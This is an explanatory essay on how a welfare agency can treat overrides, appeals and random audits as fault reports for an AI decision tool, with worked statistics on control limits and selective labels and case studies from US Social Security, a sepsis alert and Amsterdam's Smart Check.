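Outsiders forced most of the changes in those disputes, often after years of argument. An agency can also improve its own systems routinely by treating each override and each successful appeal as a report of a possible fault. The steps below come from existing programmes, researchers' proposals and ordinary quality control, but the full sequence still needs a trial.

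### The procedure

1. **Record.** For each decision, the software stores the tool's output and version, the data it used, the person who decided and that person's reasons.
2. **Code the cause.** Whoever reverses a decision says what went wrong, using a fixed list.
3. **Pool the evidence.** Analysts combine overrides, appeals and random audits, and count a case once if it appears in more than one of them.
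4. **Set triggers.** Managers decide in advance what pattern will start an inquiry.
5. **Assign an owner.** One named person has to deal with the fault by a fixed date.
6. **Test the change** before it affects anyone.
7. **Reopen past cases** that contain the same fault.
8. **Publish the result.**

The first step, recording each case, determines how much anyone can do later. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, list the minimum a case system should hold: who decided and who helped, the history of the case, the issues and outcome, and what happened on appeal. They want this information to come directly from the person deciding, because errors and delays arise when someone else codes it afterwards. An agency that uses an AI tool also needs to record the tool's version and input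 data, or its engineers can't reproduce the output.

At Dana's agency, the list of causes might look like this.

| Cause | Example | Who would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The payroll feed contains another person's earnings | The team that runs the feed |
| Model or rule | The tool adds up pay by calendar month | The provider |
| Threshold | The tool flags a trivial mismatch | The manager who set the threshold |
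| Interface | The screen hides the dates of the payments | The provider's designers |
| Staff error | A caseworker overlooks a payslip | A supervisor, through training |
| Policy | The rules don't cover a payment that arrives early | Policy officials |
| New evidence | A claimant finds a lost document | Nobody, unless the agency should have asked for it |

An appeal officer could truthfully choose "new evidence" for Dana's case without recording why the agency lacked that evidence. The form should therefore ask for the reason, and in her case the answer would be the rule. Officers should be able to choose more than one cause, and a second officer should independently code a sample of the same files. If the two often disagree, the list of causes needs clearer definitions.

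Overrides arrive sooner than appeals but include reviewers' mistakes. Appeals come only from people able and willing to bring them, and they leave out most wrong awards because a claimant has no reason to challenge a decision in her favour. Random audits can cover cases that nobody appealed. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which unappealed cases contained errors about as often as cases overall.

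They also suggest drawing more of the audit sample from types of case where errors seem likely. This saves time, but analysts must weight the results. Suppose an agency audits 100 of its 1,000 flagged refusals and finds 20 wrong, and audits 100 of its 10,000 other decisions and finds one wrong. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimated 200 errors in the first group and 100 in the second, which is 300 in 11,000, or 2.7 per cent. The unweighted figure of 21 errors in 200, or 10.5 per cent, would overstate the error rate.

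Auditors can also relax their standard when managers want better figures. Ho and colleagues suggest a way to check for this. If decisions that passed an audit are sent back on appeal as often as unaudited decisions, the agency may need to reconsider its standard.

### When a rise in reversals should start an inquiry

Suppose appeal officers at Dana's agency reverse an average of 20 decisions a month because the tool matched someone's income wrongly. In June they reverse 38. Some months will be above average by chance, so managers need to decide how large a rise should prompt an inquiry.

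If reversals happen independently and at a steady rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. A common rule in quality control is to investigate anything more than three standard deviations above the average:

limit = 20 + 3 × √20 ≈ 33.4

The June count is over the limit, so an inquiry starts. For a single cause, chance alone would produce a count of 34 or more about once every 370 months, but an agency that tracked 50 causes with the same average would get a false alarm about every seven months.

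The limit of 33 makes sense only if the number of appeals decided each month is steady. If the agency normally decides 200 appeals a month, one in ten ends in a reversal for this cause. The expected count and the limit should both rise and fall with the number of appeals.

| What happened in June | Appeals decided | Expected reversals | Limit | Actual reversals | Inquiry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
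| Nothing unusual | 200 | 20 | 33 | 38 | Yes |
| An advice centre helped more people to appeal | 400 | 40 | 59 | 38 | No |
| A confusing new form put people off | 100 | 10 | 19 | 22 | Yes |

In the last row, 22 reversals would have looked normal to a manager who watched only the raw count.

Adjusting for appeals can hide a fault too. If the tool began wrongly refusing twice as many people, with errors from every cause rising together, appeals and reversals might both double, and the share of appeals reversed for each cause would stay the same. The agency should therefore chart reversals per 1,000 decisions as well. If that figure rises while the share of appeals reversed stays flat, either the tool is making more errors or more people are challenging them, and a random audit can help to distinguish the two. Reversals should be compared with the number of decisions in the month the claims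 were originally decided. A refusal reversed in June may date from March, so a large number of decisions in March could explain a rise in reversals in June.

The Poisson assumption that appeals are independent can also fail. If a law centre files 15 similar appeals on one day, the formula will produce too many alarms. The agency can instead estimate the usual month-to-month variation from its own records.

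A more serious limitation is that this kind of chart detects only changes. If a tool has wrongly refused ten people a month since its launch, those ten are already part of the average and will never trigger an alert. The agency needs another rule for such faults, for example that any fault confirmed in five cases is assigned an owner. It also needs a way to detect small rises, such as checking six-month totals. If the true average rose from 20 to 26 reversals a month, the monthly count would take about 13 months, on average, to cross its limit. A six-month total can reveal the rise sooner, because the agency would expect 120 reversals with a limit of about 153, and the higher average would produce about 156. One very serious error, such as a refusal that leads to an eviction, should be enough to start an inquiry.

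### From the matching rule to the reopened claims

In this example, an analyst sorts the 38 files and finds that 19 concern people who are paid every four weeks and had two paydays in one calendar month. The local hospital and the two largest supermarkets pay on the same four-week cycle, so most of the wrong flags came at once. Something similar had happened a year earlier, but officers had recorded those reversals as "new evidence".

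Using the stored records, the provider's engineers rerun the 19 claims on the same version of the tool and see it add the two payments together. The agency makes its benefits manager responsible for the fix and gives her 30 days. In the meantime, she switches off the recommendation for any claim with two payments from one employer about 28 days apart, and caseworkers decide those claims themselves. If she misses the deadline, the whole income flag stops until the oversight board agrees to restart it, so the agency bears some of the burden of delay.

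The engineers rewrite the rule to count pay by the period worked, and run the old and new versions on last year's 48,000 claims. The new version drops 206 flags. Staff read those files and find that 200 were false alarms and six involved undeclared earnings. Somebody now has to decide whether to accept the six missed cases or adjust the rule again, and it is much better to do that before the new rule is in use.

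A test on stored claims can't reveal every problem with live data. *From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for evaluating clinical AI, recommends a silent trial where feasible, in which the tool processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. The agency could do this too, but it would learn almost nothing about this repair from a trial in a month with only one payday.

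The agency must also deal with the people it has already refused. Over two years the tool wrongly flagged about 400 people with four-weekly pay.

- Caseworkers overrode the flag for 150 of them and refused the other 250.
- Forty of those 250 won on appeal.
- The remaining 210 are still refused.

The agency searches its records for the same pattern of payments, reopens the 210 claims without waiting for anyone to appeal, and pays what it owes. Australia's government eventually did this on a far larger scale after Robodebt. The search should also include people who withdrew their claims after a flag, since they have no refusal on file. If a legal time limit on old decisions prevents this, officials may need new powers before they can pay.

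Good records reduce the number of files staff have to read. At ten minutes each, 210 files take 35 hours. If the agency refuses 1,000 claims a month and had stored only the words "income mismatch", staff might have to read two years of refusals, which is 24,000 files and 4,000 hours of work.

Finally, the agency publishes the fault, the dates it affected, the number of claims reopened and paid, and the rate of wrong flags before and after the repair. People the search missed can then recognise their own case and come forward. The agency can reasonably withhold details that would help someone hide income.

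### Why retraining on contested cases can mislead

Retraining would have been the wrong repair for the fault in Dana's case, even though feeding every override and reversal back into a model as a corrected example would avoid most of this work. The model might learn from the reversals that income mismatches among hospital staff are usually innocent. It would then miss real ones at the hospital and go on flagging people with four-weekly pay elsewhere.

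Even when a model needs retraining, contested cases give a distorted picture of its errors. One cause is what researchers call **selective labels**, where earlier decisions determine which cases have known outcomes. For example, a tax office that audits only the returns its model flags never learns about the fraud the model missed. Retraining on those audits would make the model better at finding the kind of fraud it already finds.

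People who appeal also differ from those who don't. Suppose the agency refuses 1,000 claims in each of two neighbourhoods and gets 100 wrong in each. The first neighbourhood has an advice centre, and 40 of the 100 people appeal and win. In the second, only five do. If engineers treat every other refusal as correct, the training data for the new model will show error rates of 4 per cent and 0.5 per cent, when both are really 10 per cent. The new model will then become more lenient towards the neighbourhood with the advice centre.

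**Reviewers' own bias** can enter a model trained on their overrides. A model trained on the choices professionals made in the JRC experiment could copy their preferences about gender and nationality. It would also learn their ordinary mistakes.

Each of the known remedies depends on an assumption that the agency should check.

| Remedy | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Staff decide a random sample of claims afresh, and engineers train or test the model on the results | The auditors are usually right, and the sample is large enough to contain rare errors |
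| Weighting | If one in ten people of a certain kind appeals, each of their appeals counts as ten cases | The records contain everything that affects both who appeals and who was wrongly refused |
| Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers | Analysts use the lenient ones' cases to see outcomes that the strict ones prevented | Chance decides who gets which case |
| Independent second decisions | Two people judge a case without seeing the tool's output or each other's answer | They don't share a bias |
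| Random exceptions | The agency pays a small random share of flagged claims, then checks them | The law allows it, and a wrong payment does little harm |

The comparison of lenient and strict decision-makers comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). Suppose one judge releases 90 per cent of defendants and another releases 80 per cent, and both get a similar mix of cases. Researchers can take the people the lenient judge released and let the algorithm choose which of them to detain until 80 per cent of her defendants remain free. They then compare the share of this group who offend with the share among those the stricter judge released. The method can't test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did, because nobody knows how the people that judge detained would have behaved.

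For most agencies, a random audit is probably the best place to start. It requires the fewest assumptions and also helps managers interpret their charts of reversals. But it is expensive, because staff have to investigate many claims in which nothing went wrong.

### What Social Security did with its appeals

The US Social Security Administration has run a programme of this kind for years, although it corrects judges' decisions rather than an AI tool's. Someone who is refused disability benefits can have a hearing before an administrative law judge and then ask the agency's Appeals Council to review the result. The Council can send the case back (a remand).

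Ray and Lubbers (2015), in *A Government Success Story*, report that the most common reasons for remand had hardly changed over the years. Judges got their cases back and kept making the same mistakes. Council members knew from experience what these mistakes were, but had no data they could use to argue for changes in policy or training.

From 2008, the Council's staff recorded their findings in a structured form. Members mapped the paths a judge should follow to reach each of about 2,000 possible outcomes and turned them into more than 500 questions. A reviewer answers only the questions that fit the case. According to Ho and colleagues, the Council also identified 156 types of error, grouped them into ten categories and gave each a code.

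The agency used the data to build training modules around the reasons for remand, so that a judge could study the error she had made. If a judge's figures looked unusual, lawyers reviewed 60 or more of that judge's decisions, examined some in depth and reported to senior managers. Heat maps, which use colour to highlight the high values in a table, showed which errors nearly all judges made. The Council took these shared errors as a sign that the policy itself was unclear, and the agency used the findings to clarify its rules.

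| Measure | 2010 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remands as a share of the Council's decisions | 21.8% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Court remands as a share of new court cases | 49.5% | 37.2% | 47.4% |
| Appeals to the Council as a share of decisions open to appeal | 39.5% | 37.6% | 37.4% |

The Council's own remands fell sharply, but the Council both ran the programme and decided which cases to send back, so a more lenient Council would produce the same figures. The courts are a more independent check, and their remand rate fell by a quarter before returning almost to where it had started. That rate compares a year's remands with the same year's new cases, so a change in the number of new cases can also move it. The figures are before-and-after comparisons, made while the agency was changing other things, such as how many cases it assigned to some judges. Ray also played a central part in the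 work he describes. The feedback probably helped, though we can't say by how much.

The programme had the opposite of the usual problem with appeals. The lawyers' reviews of unusual judges could lead to new training or clearer policy, but the agency generally left the reviewed decisions unchanged, even when they were wrong. Most of those decisions had awarded benefits, so claimants kept payments they may not have been entitled to. The random samples covered about 3,500 to 7,100 cases a year, also mainly awards. In 2015 the Council hoped to sample refusals that nobody had appealed, where a wrongly refused claimant is least likely to get help, but it had not yet started.

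The judges can also challenge the feedback. In the scheme Ho and colleagues describe, a judge who disagrees with a remand can ask the Council member who ordered it to reconsider. If they still disagree, two managers from each side meet to decide. A successful objection improves the judge's quality statistics. The call workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed in Allegheny County described no comparable process.

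The Social Security Administration publishes some of its findings in *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the AC on Remands of RRs*, which covers 2010 to 2024. In 2010 the most common reason, a poor assessment of how a claimant's mental condition limited her ability to work, made up only 6.3 per cent of reasons cited. The four most common together made up about a fifth. An agency with errors this varied can't expect one fix to reduce its total much, so it needs a procedure it can repeat many times.

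Social Security later built a tool called Insight, which flags more than 30 kinds of possible error in draft decisions, such as a contradiction between two findings. Ho and colleagues report that its adoption was associated with faster work and fewer errors, but that nobody had evaluated it rigorously.

### A hospital alert and a welfare pilot

Nurses' complaints also led the University of Michigan's hospitals to pause an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in April 2020. The nurses said it went off too often. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts from the same commercial model rose by 43 per cent as the pandemic began, while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The model had been built on earlier patients, and hospitals were now using it on people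 with Covid. Pausing the alert spared the nurses frequent interruptions, but it presumably also removed some correct warnings.

Amsterdam's Smart Check tool scored welfare applications to help decide which ones staff should investigate. MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city's own tests found bias against applicants who weren't Dutch, and that the developers adjusted the training data to reduce it. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates that advises the city opposed the project. When the city tried the revised tool on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often than others and worked no better than the caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

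The adjustment worked on past data but failed on new applicants, possibly because the model had learned from earlier investigations and so had outcomes only for people the city had chosen to investigate. The pilot was still useful because it exposed the problem while the tool was on trial. No adjustment to the data could have satisfied the critics who objected to scoring applicants for suspicion at all.

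### Who may change the tool

A repair can introduce new faults, so organisations need rules about who may change a system and how. US medical device regulation offers one model. According to Saini and colleagues, a *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer specify certain changes to a device in advance, along with how it will develop, test and introduce them, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps its oversight. The FDA also expects the plan to assess the effects of the changes. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time.

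Dana's agency could reach a similar agreement with its provider. It might let engineers adjust a threshold within set limits if the new version passes an agreed test, but require the board's approval for a new source of data. Such an agreement speeds up only the changes that somebody foresaw. Nobody at the agency had thought about four-weekly pay, so this repair would still have needed separate approval.

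Saini and colleagues also want hospitals to decide in advance what will trigger an alert, a stop, a return to the previous version or retesting. Their framework is a proposal without results, but the reasoning is sound, because people who have just installed an update, and perhaps announced it, may be slow to admit that it has failed.

**Rollback**, or going back to the previous version, works only if someone has kept that version in working order. It also brings back the old faults. If the agency withdrew its new pay rule, it would have to restore the temporary arrangement for double paydays at the same time, or the tool would flag cleaners again. Rollback does nothing for people whose claims the faulty version has already affected, so the agency must be able to find them by version number.

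The agency often isn't free to make the repair. A contract may forbid it to alter the supplier's model or even inspect the code. The agency also has reason to hesitate under the EU AI Act, because a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The provider may in turn depend on another company. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with an Italian bank on hiring tools built around another company's language model. The firm that builds such a tool is responsible for its compliance but may lack technical information that only the model's supplier has. The employer that uses the tool has even less information with which to oversee it.

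Without changing the model, a deployer can still ignore a flag, add a question to a form, give staff new instructions or send certain claims straight to a person. Gaube and colleagues would also class these measures as systemic oversight. They may be enough for a fault like the one in Dana's case, although staff then have to work around the tool indefinitely.

The agency can best deal with the other limits before it signs the contract. It could ask for access to the logs, a deadline for repairs, notice before each update and the right to stay on an earlier version. It should also make sure that claimants can see the information they need to appeal, which Idaho's working group overlooked.

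### Reusing a challenge as a precedent

Some developers want a successful challenge to influence similar cases before the system is repaired. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a prototype for labelling industrial data. AI agents propose a label and argue for or against it, citing documents. A human reviewer can accept, reject, change or add arguments, and the software then recalculates the scores and chooses the highest-scoring label. The record includes the evidence and the reviewer's changes.

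The example is a temperature sensor in a ventilation unit. Its name suggests that it measures the air leaving the unit, but the manual places it in the chamber where two streams of air mix. The two labels start with nearly equal scores, 0.045 and 0.044. When the reviewer rejects an argument based only on the name and adds one based on the manual, the score for mixed air rises to 1.758. The scores aren't probabilities. Rejecting a single argument can change them a great deal, so the result depends heavily on the reviewer's competence.

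The proposed next step is a gate that would let only verified decisions become precedents, which the agents would retrieve when they encountered a similar sensor. A reviewer could later withdraw a bad precedent, and the system would flag every decision that had relied on it. If a benefits agency had a similar system, staff would see the ruling on Dana's two paydays beside the next cleaner's claim, and they could find the claims that a mistaken ruling had affected.

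Very little of this has been tested. The demonstration uses an invented site with 247 sensors and other data points, 18 of them ambiguous, and the full process ran on just one. The software doesn't yet add verified decisions to its library of precedents, and a second edit to an argument overwrites the first, so the record isn't permanent. Akhtar and Freeman, who work for the database company MongoDB and the equipment maker Trane, say the effects on workload and decision quality are still unmeasured. They propose to study whether precedents make later decisions more accurate, and how far a wrong precedent spreads before someone withdraws it. Benefit claims would be a harder test than sensors, because a manual can settle where a sensor sits, while two families with similar files may have quite different circumstances.
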